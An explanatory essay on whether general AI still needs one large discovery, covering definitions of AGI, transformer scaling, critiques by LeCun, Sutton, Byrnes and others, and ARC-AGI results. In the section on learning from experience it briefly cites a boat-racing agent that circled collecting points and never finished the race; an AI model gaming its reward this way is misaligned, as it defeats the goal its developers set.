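# Is One Large Discovery Still Needed for General AI, and Does More Research Spending Bring It Closer?

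## What does it mean to say that general AI is one discovery away?

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. The systems closest to it today are large language models, which are neural networks that developers train first to predict the next piece of a text and then to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Researchers disagree about whether further work on these models will lead to general AI or whether the field first needs another idea as large as the ones that produced them. Some of those who think it needs such an idea conclude that general AI is decades away. Others expect the field to find the idea fairly soon because it has so many people and so much money.

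### How a language model comes about

Nearly all current language models use the transformer, a network design that a team at Google published in 2017. Software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through many layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, drawing more on the most relevant ones, and a second step transforms the result. The output is a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the network's parameters, or weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them.

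In pretraining, the developer runs the network over text from the web and books, and the network assigns probabilities to the next token at each point. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Over a very large body of text, the network learns grammar, facts and a good deal about how people reason in writing. Developers found that the predictions keep improving as they add computation, data and parameters. Scaling means improving models through these additions while keeping largely the same methods.

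Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, so developers train it further to answer questions, using examples of good answers and people's ratings of the model's own answers. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the news site Transformer, describes this stage as mostly getting the model to express agreeably what it has already stored. Developers then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They give the model tasks with checkable answers, such as code or mathematical proofs, and a program checks each attempt. Attempts that pass earn a reward, and training makes the steps that led to them more likely. The article attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use to this trial and error, though most of the models' knowledge still comes from pretraining.

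After that the weights stop changing. Whatever a user types goes into the context, which is the text the network uses to make each prediction. When the model uses a tool, it writes a search query or a command, ordinary software runs it, and the result is added to the context as more text. A model can therefore look up a fact it never learned and use it well, but still start the next session with the same weights as before. The blog post *Continual Learning* gives the example of a home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week. Continual learning, meaning lasting learning from experience after deployment, is a leading candidate for what current models lack.

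### Two definitions, two answers

Whether anything is still missing depends partly on how general AI is defined. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scores models on ten equally weighted domains derived from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychometric classification of human abilities, using tasks adapted from those that psychologists give to people. Only a score of 100% counts as AGI.

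On that scale, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and nearly full marks for general knowledge. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a system with 90% overall and a zero there would have a kind of amnesia, and they advise against reading the total without the scores for each domain.

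GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, shows how far the two definitions differ. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said people may later date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model. One can at least argue that Astra meets the Charter's definition. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials do not formally claim that Astra is AGI, and gives its scores as 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. Those scores hardly establish that Astra outperforms humans at most valuable work, but the shortfall is one of degree, and more of the same training might remove it.

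GPT-5's zero for memory storage looks different, because it results from the model's fixed weights. The scores are a year old and models have improved a great deal since, but in April 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, still listed continual learning and memory among the unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Readers who use the ten-domain definition can point to a specific missing ability, while those who use the Charter's may see only a system that needs to get better at its job.

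Much then depends on whether memory counts when outside software supplies it. Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments whose rules the player must work out. Business Standard reports that it scored 62.7% under the standard test, which discards the model's reasoning after every move, and 99.9% under a setup that lets the same model keep it. Reasoning kept for the length of a game is closer to working memory than to lasting learning, so the result doesn't close the gap in lasting learning, but it does show how much a system's apparent ability can depend on what surrounds the network. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long contexts and document retrieval as "contortions" that mask a missing ability, but under the Charter's definition they are as good as that ability if they get the work done.

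Neither definition is stricter in every respect. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the ten-domain standard leaves out autonomous agency and does not settle whether performance under prompting is enough, so a system could conceivably meet that standard but not the Charter's. Other definitions focus on learning. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists one in which AGI is a system that can efficiently acquire new skills, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) favors speed of adaptation as the measure.

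The choice also matters for forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and people checked, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, though the two milestones sound nearly the same.

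The definition "most cognitive work at least as well as people" is closer to the Charter than to the ten domains, because it is based on the work done rather than the mental abilities behind it. Memory is still a problem under this definition, since a lot of cognitive work consists of learning a particular job over months. It is an open question whether notes, retrieval and long contexts can do for a deployed model what ordinary memory does for an employee.

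### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who says that today's methods will or won't "get there" may be making any of four claims.

- No new idea is needed. More computation, data and training of the present kinds will lead to general AI.
- Many small improvements are needed, each of them the sort of thing that research teams find every month. Progress then depends on steady work, and nobody has to wait for an event.
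- One large discovery is needed, an idea that changes how developers build or train AI systems about as much as deep learning or the transformer did. Sources often call this a new paradigm. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is among the best-known researchers who look for one outside language models.
- Several large discoveries are needed. If each builds on the one before, the waits add up. If separate teams can look for them at the same time, the field waits for the slowest.

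Actual opinions often span more than one of these claims. Hassabis, quoted by the news site Transformer, thinks existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", and puts the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still needed at roughly 50%. The first possibility is a version of the small-improvements claim. The second covers both one discovery and several, which differ more than the phrase suggests.

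Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, add an intermediate size. They sort advances into business-as-usual research, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024, and paradigm shifts on the scale of the pretrained transformer. Going through the domains in which GPT-5 lost points, they judge that ordinary engineering can probably deal with all of them except continual learning. That one needs a breakthrough, they think, but probably not a paradigm shift. So they too hold that AGI is one discovery away, and they mean something a good deal smaller than LeCun does. (Khoja is a co-author of the ten-domain definition, and the two are counting the steps to a high score on it.)

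### How large is large?

We need a test for what counts as a discovery, and the step from recurrent networks to the transformer offers one. A recurrent network, such as the well-known LSTM (long short-term memory), reads a text in order and carries forward a running summary, so anything it needs later must be kept in that summary. A transformer can look directly at every earlier position in the text.

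In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much less computation transformers need than LSTMs to reach the same performance. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is f(C) when the old method uses an amount of computation C and the new one matches its performance with C/f(C). They trained small models of both types, with at most 29 million parameters, and fitted curves to the results. The LSTM was 7.9 times less efficient than the transformer at a modest level of performance and 29 times less efficient at a more demanding level. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2017 gave a gap of about 77 times.

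The team got quite different results for routine improvements. It replaced newer versions of components such as activation functions, normalization (a rescaling of the numbers inside the network) and learning-rate schedules with older ones. Most of the improvements gave less than a twofold gain, and together they gave less than a tenfold gain. The benefit also did not grow with scale. A modern transformer and one without the tested post-2017 components improved at almost the same rate as computation increased.

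A little algebra shows why the rate matters. Suppose that the reducible part of a model's prediction error falls as A·C^(−a) under the old method and as B·C^(−b) under the new one. Setting the two errors equal gives a gain of

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b).

If the exponents a and b are equal, C drops out and the gain is a constant factor, as with a routine efficiency improvement. If b is larger, the gain grows as computation increases. This evidence suggests that the transformer changed the exponent.

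The figure of 77 is less certain than the contrast. It comes from extrapolating from very small models and is sensitive to the fitted exponent for the LSTM, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. A gain can also grow with scale without being a large discovery. When developers learned in 2022 to use more data for a given size of model, the benefit grew with computation, but it stayed below a factor of ten over much of the relevant range, and the design of the networks didn't change.

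A worse problem with using efficiency alone is that it can miss important advances. Instruction training made language models far more useful without making pretraining more efficient. A method that let deployed models learn lastingly from their work could be the missing discovery even if it didn't lower their prediction error. It therefore seems reasonable to call a discovery large if it improves efficiency by many tens of times and the gain grows with scale, or if it gives systems an important ability that older methods can't reach at any practical scale. Reasoning models fall short of at least the first criterion, since Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to them was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining computation. This fits with Khoja and Hiscott placing them in the middle category.

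### The argument in steps

Some people think general AI is far off because an idea is still missing. Scott Alexander argues against this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, and a tighter version of his argument is roughly as follows.

1. General AI requires a large new discovery.
2. Research effort on AI has grown greatly over the past decade.
3. More research effort brings large discoveries sooner.
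4. So the need for a discovery delays general AI less than one would think.

Each step of the argument can be wrong even if the others are right. The first is wrong if general AI needs no further discovery, because then there is no wait to shorten and the argument doesn't apply. It is also wrong if several discoveries are needed, in which case growth in research may shorten the wait for each one but still leave a long total wait.

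In the second step, "research effort" may mean researcher-years, money or computation for experiments, and these need not grow together. Nearly all of the growth might also have gone into scaling the present methods, in which case about as many people as before could be looking for a replacement.

The third step is a claim about how discovery works, and it isn't obviously true. Ideas may get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. Many teams may try the same few things. Some discoveries may have to wait for a faster chip or a result in another field, in which case adding researchers wouldn't make them happen sooner.

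Even if all three premises are true, they show only that general AI will arrive sooner than it would have with less research, and it could still be far off. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the discovery would have taken sixty years at the research effort of 2015 and that today's effort cuts this to twenty. All three premises would be true, but general AI would still be two decades away, plus the time it takes to turn the idea into a working system. The conclusion also gives no reason to revise an estimate that already allowed for the growth in research.

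Astral Codex Ten describes the view that language models can never be AGI, that a new paradigm is needed, and that AGI is therefore too far off to worry about. This conclusion follows only if we assume that discoveries of this size are rare or that this one is unusually hard. Hassabis does not make that assumption. He gives even odds that a big idea or two is missing, yet Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reports that he now expects AGI within two to three years. His date deserves some discount because he runs a laboratory that is trying to build AGI, but the two opinions are consistent.

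## Why do some researchers think language models need a radically new idea?

Researchers who expect language models to fall short of general AI disagree about why. Some think the models predict the wrong thing. Others think the models learn from the wrong source, stop learning too early, need far too much data, or lack explicit rules. Some of these arguments identify the obstacle more precisely than others, which makes them easier to test.

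### A model of the world

"We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," Yann LeCun said before he left Meta, as Transformer reports. He thinks the models lack a usable world model, an internal representation that predicts how a situation will change, particularly after an action. Someone about to push a glass across a table can roughly predict where it will end up and reject a bad push without trying it. LeCun doubts that a system can learn to do this by predicting text.

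Video is hard to predict directly because nobody can list every possible next frame, whereas a language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens and can give each one a probability. Most of the differences between possible frames don't matter, but a model that predicts pixels still has to try to predict them. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the exact position of each blade of grass in a field.

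LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which he proposed in 2022. It predicts an abstract description of whatever is missing. V-JEPA 2, a model that LeCun and his colleagues built at Meta, learned in this way from more than a million hours of internet video:

1. Software cuts a clip into small patches and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible patches into lists of numbers, which are the clip's representation.
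3. A second network, the predictor, takes this representation and the positions of the hidden patches, and predicts the representation of the hidden parts.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and supplies the target.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the predictor to bring the prediction closer to the target.

The quantity that training reduces is

‖P(m, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁,

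where x is the clip with patches missing, y is the full clip, m marks the missing positions, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and Ē is the slow copy. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. Pixels never enter the comparison, so the encoder is free to leave out the grass.

With that freedom, the encoder could produce the same numbers for every clip. The predictions would then always be correct but would carry no information about the clips. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, calls this representation collapse. V-JEPA 2 avoids it by setting the copy's weights to a moving average of the encoder's past weights, rather than updating them by gradient descent.

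At this stage the model can fill gaps in a video but does not take actions into account. Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with the position, orientation and grip of its hand in each frame. The predictor takes the current frame and a proposed movement and estimates the representation of the next frame. The videos had no labels showing what the task was or whether the robot succeeded.

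To set the robot a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The planner looks for the movements a₁, …, a_T that minimize

‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁,

where s is the state of the arm, and z and z_goal are the representations of the current view and of the photograph. It samples many sequences of movements at random, keeps the ones with the best predicted outcomes, and samples again around those. After several rounds the robot carries out only the first movement, the camera takes a new picture and the search starts again.

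The team tried this on arms in two laboratories missing from the training data. In three reaching tests, the hand came within 4 cm of its target. The system also picked up and placed unfamiliar objects without training on the task. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of world models, gives a planning time of about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for a planner that generates video.

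That is a good result from 62 hours of robot data, but it is still far from general planning. Each movement covers at most about 13 cm. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers broke the goal into parts themselves by supplying two intermediate photographs and deciding in advance how many steps each stage would take. LeCun hopes that world models will eventually break down goals on their own, including abstract ones such as entering a new market. The predictor also gives a single answer where several futures are possible. The review mentions a probabilistic version, which its developers have so far tested only in theory and in toy experiments.

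The robot results leave open whether a language model could acquire a world model, because Assran and colleagues compared their system with a robot model trained to copy demonstrations and with a video generator. Two older studies described by Transformer are more relevant, and they support opposite answers. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The model developed an internal representation of the board and used it to play. In a later study, transformers learned to give almost flawless turn-by-turn directions for New York City, yet the map implied by their internal representations was full of nonsensical routes and physically impossible streets.

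The two results are compatible. In Othello, the list of moves fully determines the position, and it is hard to tell which moves are legal without knowing the position. But a model can give good taxi directions using separate local patterns, at least until something unusual happens. A text predictor probably builds about as much of a world model as its training requires. If so, LeCun has identified a real weakness, but the claim that text prediction can never produce a usable world model is too strong.

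His alternative also has much in common with language models. The encoder and predictor in V-JEPA 2 are both transformers, and the system improved when the team added data, parameters, training time and resolution. The team also connected the encoder to a language model, which then answered questions about videos well. The difference is the training objective, which could still be a large discovery but might reach the public as a component of a language model.

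### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton and his former doctoral student David Silver object to language models learning mostly from what people have written. They want a system to learn from the consequences of its own actions.

This puts Sutton in an odd position, because supporters of scaling often cite his essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that general methods that use a lot of computation usually beat attempts to build human reasoning into a machine. Scaled-up language models seem to confirm that view, but they get most of their knowledge from humans.

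Temporal difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto described mathematically in the 1980s, shows what learning without a human example involves. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the total reward it can expect from situation s. After an action takes it to situation s′ with reward r, it makes the correction

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here α sets the size of the correction and γ makes later rewards count for less. If things turn out better than the agent expected, it raises its estimate of how good the previous situation was. It can do this after every action, without anyone showing it examples of good actions.

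Silver's best evidence is AlphaZero, which his team at DeepMind presented in 2017. A single algorithm learned several board games by playing against itself, and it beat the leading chess program without having seen a human game. Silver left DeepMind in 2026 and, according to Transformer, is betting that superintelligence will come from experience and play, without any imitation of human data. The same way of learning might help a system predict how a protein folds, even though the tricks it learns in chess wouldn't.

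One reply is that developers of language models already do some of this, since reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards takes up a growing share of training. If developers can keep extending it, the field will move toward Sutton and Silver's approach in small steps. To show that a large discovery is needed, Sutton and Silver would have to show that starting from human text limits how far a system can go. AlphaZero's success at board games doesn't establish that for work in general.

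It is also hard to define a reward for most jobs. Chess has clear rules and a clear winner, and a computer can easily play millions of games, but most jobs have none of these features. Animals can learn in open-ended situations where it is hard to tell which action earned the reward, while models trained on checkable tasks still struggle there. A badly chosen reward can also teach the wrong behavior. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A general way to learn without a clear score might well count as a large discovery, but pure reinforcement learning needs it at least as much as language models do.

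### Imitating a learner

The most precise argument concerns continual learning. Byrnes (2026) claims in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that a network cannot gain the ability to keep learning just by imitating something that has it. He warns readers against concluding that language models are stupid or that they cannot scale to superintelligence.

He sets a high bar for what counts as continual learning. His examples include AlphaZero playing a million games against itself and a person spending twenty years in a new career. Both acquire new ways of understanding things, each building on earlier ones. No set of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old becomes an expert. He complains that people who discuss language models treat the problem as losing track of information, and so propose longer contexts and better notes. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues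 (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, agree that the field largely frames continual learning as managing the context.

Byrnes imagines a transformer that trains by predicting the moves of another program as that program learns the Atari game Breakout. The learner starts with random weights and gets better over a million updates. Then the transformer's weights stop changing and it plays on alone. Byrnes asks whether it will keep improving, as the learner would, until it plays better than anything it saw in training.

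He thinks it won't. The transformer's weights are fixed, so it would have to work out in its temporary activations how millions of further updates would change the learner's weights, with each update depending on the one before. An ideal imitator that could search all possible programs would find the learner's algorithm and run it, but real training only finds the transformer that imitates the learner most closely. He accepts that a model can imitate a few updates this way, but sees no practical substitute for carrying out millions of them. A system that did carry them out would itself be a learning algorithm, and its ability to learn would not come from imitation.

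Commenters on the post objected that a model can write things down. A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, which limits how many steps of reasoning fit into one pass. But when the model writes out its reasoning, the last layer's output becomes text that the first layer can use in the next pass, so longer text allows more steps. One commenter suggested that a model could explain a new concept to itself in writing, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations it can absorb quickly.

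Byrnes answers with another thought experiment. A model is trained on data with no trace of linear algebra, then given several textbooks on the subject in its context and asked to go beyond them. For every token it writes, the network starts again with the same weights and has one pass to understand matrices and then eigenvectors, which make no sense without matrices. Any notes it writes only add to the text it has to understand in that pass. A student with the same books changes as she studies, so after some weeks she can follow sentences that meant nothing to her before. Nobody has run this experiment, but Byrnes is confident the model would fail.

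The two sides agree that current models are bad at this kind of learning. They disagree about whether any text could teach a network the concepts of a field that was not in its training data. The commenter thinks such a text might exist for a near-future model. The commenter adds that automating AI research may not require learning this deep, because much of the needed theory is already in the training data.

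Several research groups have trained transformers on records of other agents learning, and report that the transformers learned how to learn. Byrnes suspects that they only copied strategies their teachers discovered later in the record. He proposes cutting the record off before the teacher becomes good and checking whether the transformer still improves beyond anything it saw, which would be easier than removing linear algebra from the internet. One commenter offered a paper as a counterexample, then conceded that its main graph could not show whether this happens.

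Other replies point to methods that the argument doesn't cover. In February 2026 the company Sakana presented a method in which one network reads a document and directly produces a small set of weight changes for another. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning, but his argument is about imitation. He believes developers can't turn later training into a real continual learner, but he leaves that question outside the scope of his post. The case against such methods is therefore much less developed than the case against imitation.

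Also, most work may not need what he describes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026), a blog post, proposes that a model finish each task by writing a few short notes to keep permanently in its context and longer documentation to store on disk. In the post's hypothetical example, a model has room for 500,000 tokens of notes and adds 1,000 after each of ten tasks a day, so the space lasts 50 days. By then, a new model may be ready to take over the notes and compress them. Developers could also train models to write better notes by rewarding a model when a later copy performs well with its notes.

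The blog post concedes that notes only provide information, and that real gains in intelligence have to wait for the next model. Byrnes says something similar, but he is thinking of people who build a new science from nothing, while the post is about a model that answers the phone for a particular company. If general AI means AI that can do most cognitive work, the phone job counts, and so do the many jobs like it. The lack of continual learning therefore looks like a much more serious obstacle to original research than to ordinary employment.

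People at the leading companies tend to be more optimistic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying there is some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Neither statement describes what the solution would be.

### Learning from less

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, complains more broadly that models generalize much worse than people do. His opinion carries weight partly because his work in 2012 helped show how powerful scaling could be. He describes the years up to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and he says the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

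The Transformer article's writer needed 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a license in Florida. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, and it still makes odd mistakes. Waymo's system isn't a language model, so the comparison suggests a weakness in deep learning as a whole. If so, a new idea that fixed only language models would be too narrow.

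The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because a teenager who starts to drive has had many years of practice in seeing and moving, and has a brain shaped by evolution. Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organization Convergent Research, suggests that people may not be better at learning in general, only at learning the things that matter in the human world. Pretraining might then be an expensive equivalent of evolution and childhood, and the fair question would be how much further training a pretrained model needs to learn one more skill.

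Developers may also be able to make up for poor generalization by spending money on data. If a company can generate enough examples of every kind of valuable work, its model doesn't have to learn from only a few. This approach fails where examples are scarce, as they are in new research and in jobs that depend on one firm's private practices. Sutskever's diagnosis is plausible, but it describes a symptom. It offers no mechanism comparable to the one in the Breakout example, so it is hard to say what kind of idea would fix the problem or how large that idea would have to be.

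### Symbols and rules

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that statistical pattern recognition cannot produce robust generalization. In 2019, he and Ernest Davis argued that people generalize by composition, putting known parts together in new ways. Someone who understands "the dog chased the cat" also understands "the cat chased the dog," even though that rarely happens. Neurosymbolic researchers want to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules so that machines can generalize this way reliably.

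Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, apply the argument to current models. They say that language models reason deeply only in domains such as mathematics and programming, where people have already worked out rigorous abstractions. Elsewhere, developers hope that abstractions will emerge as a by-product of more data. They accept that transformers can learn to compose concepts, but say that whether they do depends on the training data, how developers set the network's initial weights and the network's structure.

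Their remedy is to build the abstractions first. One form is a knowledge graph, a network of concepts connected by named relations, such as a drug that blocks an enzyme. Software can follow the connections to generate training problems with answers known to be correct. Each small model trains on problems from one domain, and another model divides a question among them. For a new medicine, it might send one part to the biochemistry model and another to the law model. An existing system, AlphaGeometry, combines a learned model with symbolic reasoning in a narrow field. The model guides a program that makes valid deductions, and together they solve geometry problems at the level of the Mathematical Olympiad.

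Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who co-founded Unreasonable Labs, makes a different version of this argument. He compares a language model to a net that always has small holes, however finely it is woven. In his view, people invent new concepts by continually revising a graph of the concepts they have, while a model with fixed weights can only recombine what it has stored. His company reported that its system had proposed a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, with overlapping scales like those of a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor then gave the same problem to an ordinary language model and got a similar design that looked passable to them, though neither is an engineer. Scientists have published on such structures for decades, so the example is poor evidence that a symbolic component is necessary.

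Past experience is evidence against the older form of this program. In the 1970s researchers interviewed doctors and wrote down hundreds of rules for diagnosing infections, but the rules left out whatever the doctors couldn't put into words. The newer proposals avoid some of this loss by letting neural networks do the learning, which also makes them less radical. Language models already write programs, run them and use proof checkers, so researchers can add a good deal of symbolic machinery through ordinary engineering. Belova and colleagues may therefore be right about the missing abstractions even if no large discovery is needed. Cao's demand for a system that forms its own new concepts is harder to meet, and it is close to what Byrnes means by continual learning.

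### One missing idea or several?

These diagnoses imply different research directions. LeCun would change what a model predicts, while Sutton and Silver would change where its experience comes from. Byrnes expects a new learning algorithm that keeps changing the weights. Belova and colleagues would have people construct abstractions, which is close to what Sutton's Bitter Lesson advises against.

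Some of the best-informed people in the field disagree about what language models are missing, which is a fair point against their criticism. At least several of them are probably wrong about the remedy, and a few may have mistaken a temporary weakness for a permanent one. But they could all still be right that something is missing.

The diagnoses also overlap. Byrnes's examples of real learning are the kind of algorithms that Sutton and Silver work on. LeCun's full plan includes a second system that acts and learns from the consequences. An agent with a good world model could simulate actions and so would need less experience, which would partly address Sutskever's complaint. A single method for learning efficiently from experience, and for continuing to do so after deployment, might answer most of the critics.

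Bakshi (2026), by contrast, argues in *What General Intelligence Requires* that no single change of architecture can produce general AI. Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, lists 23 requirements for general intelligence drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. One is that symbols must connect to things in the world. Others concern the ability to take part in institutions or to deal with competing interests. He bases his conclusion on the claim that none of these requirements reduces to another.

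That conclusion doesn't follow, because two abilities can be distinct and still come from one way of learning. Pretraining on text, for example, improved translation, programming and legal writing together. Nobody designed GPT-4 to understand what others believe, yet Bakshi cites studies in which it matched or exceeded people on most tests of that ability. Another study, however, found that models did much worse when researchers reworded the questions. Bakshi also acknowledges that some of his requirements may be reducible or less fundamental than they look, and he examines only six in depth. His list is a useful warning against claiming success too early, but it is weak evidence that the field needs many discoveries.

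The odds that general AI needs a large discovery depend heavily on whether the gaps are connected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that critics have named five gaps and each has a 20% chance of blocking general AI until someone makes a large discovery. If the gaps are independent, the chance that at least one blocks it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The chance of exactly one is about 41%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%. If all five critics describe the same gap, the chance that a large discovery is needed is only 20%, and one would be enough. A reader who finds each critic only mildly convincing could therefore reasonably put the chance that a large discovery is needed almost anywhere between 20% and 67%. The overlap among the diagnoses is a reason to expect fewer separate discoveries than there are critics.

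### How common is this view?

In a survey for a March 2025 panel report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI.

The survey question was about scaling, though people often cite this figure as if three-quarters of researchers were waiting for a new paradigm. Someone who expects general AI to come from a hundred modest improvements in memory, training data and tools would also have answered "unlikely", as would someone who thinks it needs several large discoveries. The survey therefore gives, at best, an upper limit on how many respondents thought the field needs a large discovery. It is also a year and a half old, and "current approaches" now include much more reinforcement learning than they did then.

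Demis Hassabis gives even odds that one or two big ideas are missing. His estimate is more useful than the survey result because it addresses directly whether a large discovery is needed. He could have given the survey's majority answer without thinking one was necessary.

His AGI forecasts have shortened quickly. In December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide. By May 2026 he was suggesting 2030 or possibly sooner, and he has since moved to 2028 or 2029, partly because of progress with agents that carry out multi-step tasks. He has acknowledged that he chose some of his more urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology seriously, so his private estimate may have changed less than his public one.

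## What does recent progress show about whether a new idea is needed?

Several explanations can fit the results of the past two years, so it helps to start with a test proposed beforehand. Sarma and colleagues offer one in their April 2026 RAND report, published five months before GPT-6 Astra. The report's text is largely machine-drafted, which is a reason to set aside its forecasts, but readers can judge the test's logic for themselves.

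The test is meant to separate two positions on scaling. Supporters of "continuation and sufficiency" point out that scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude and see no principled reason for the laws to fail. They expect synthetic data to make up for scarce text, and they take the models' broad abilities as a sign that the models are learning something general. Supporters of "plateau and insufficiency" think the present approach has limits that more computation cannot remove. They also worry about data, since one estimate is that good public text will run out between 2026 and 2032.

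Both camps expect scores on familiar benchmarks to keep rising, so rising scores can't settle the question. Sarma and colleagues would check whether the gains from training runs that cost $10 billion or more carry over to unfamiliar tasks, causal inference and long problems with many steps. Gains that carry over would support the first position, while performance that stays brittle despite a massive increase in computation would support the second.

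Developers change their methods and spending at the same time, and they seldom publish what a model cost to train. A model that passes the test shows that current development carries over to new tasks, but doesn't show that scale alone was responsible.

### Puzzles that nobody can learn by heart

ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, is the best-known attempt to measure performance on unfamiliar tasks. Each task in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, contains two to six pairs of small colored grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might make objects fall as if under gravity, for example, or remove everything except the largest shape. The system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule changes from one task to the next, so remembering old answers is little help (Cognizant, *Small AI Model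 Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1*, 2026).

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with skill at tasks one can prepare for. In early December 2024, the paper described the ARC-AGI test as still unbeaten after five years. GPT-3 had scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. About two weeks after the paper, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation (ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024).

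A system can do well on ARC-AGI-1 without being at all general. In September 2026, Cognizant reported that a small transformer, with 75 million parameters, had solved about 76% of the public tasks. It was trained only on ARC data, and training and testing together took a little over four hours on one chip. The same model scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2025), similarly says that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but rather little about how close a system is to human intelligence.

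ARC-AGI-2 kept the format and made the puzzles harder. The best systems reached 40–50% by December 2025. The forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* (2026) quotes a press report that gives Chollet's explanation. He believes OpenAI spent "tens of millions" on computation to train models specifically for this test, using the public puzzles to generate more of the same kind. If he is right, keeping the test questions secret is not enough, because few of them will be new to a model that has practiced on a huge number of similar puzzles.

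ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to try actions to learn what they do, work out what counts as winning and then plan how to win. Because the player acts and watches the result, the games also test a simple kind of causal reasoning. The score compares the number of actions with a human baseline, so a player who finds the solution by luck after many wasted moves gets less credit. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored about 48% on the public ones.

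When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the newsletter Pure Signal AI Intelligence (2026) called it the "hardest reality check yet" for claims about AGI, because every leading model scored below 0.5%. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a very different result.

| Test | Date | System | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | ARC Prize |
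| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Gemini Pro | 0.37% | Pure Signal AI Intelligence |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | OpenAI |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% on the standard harness, 99.9% with OpenAI's context management | ARC Prize |

With OpenAI's context management, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, says this surprised it. It had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

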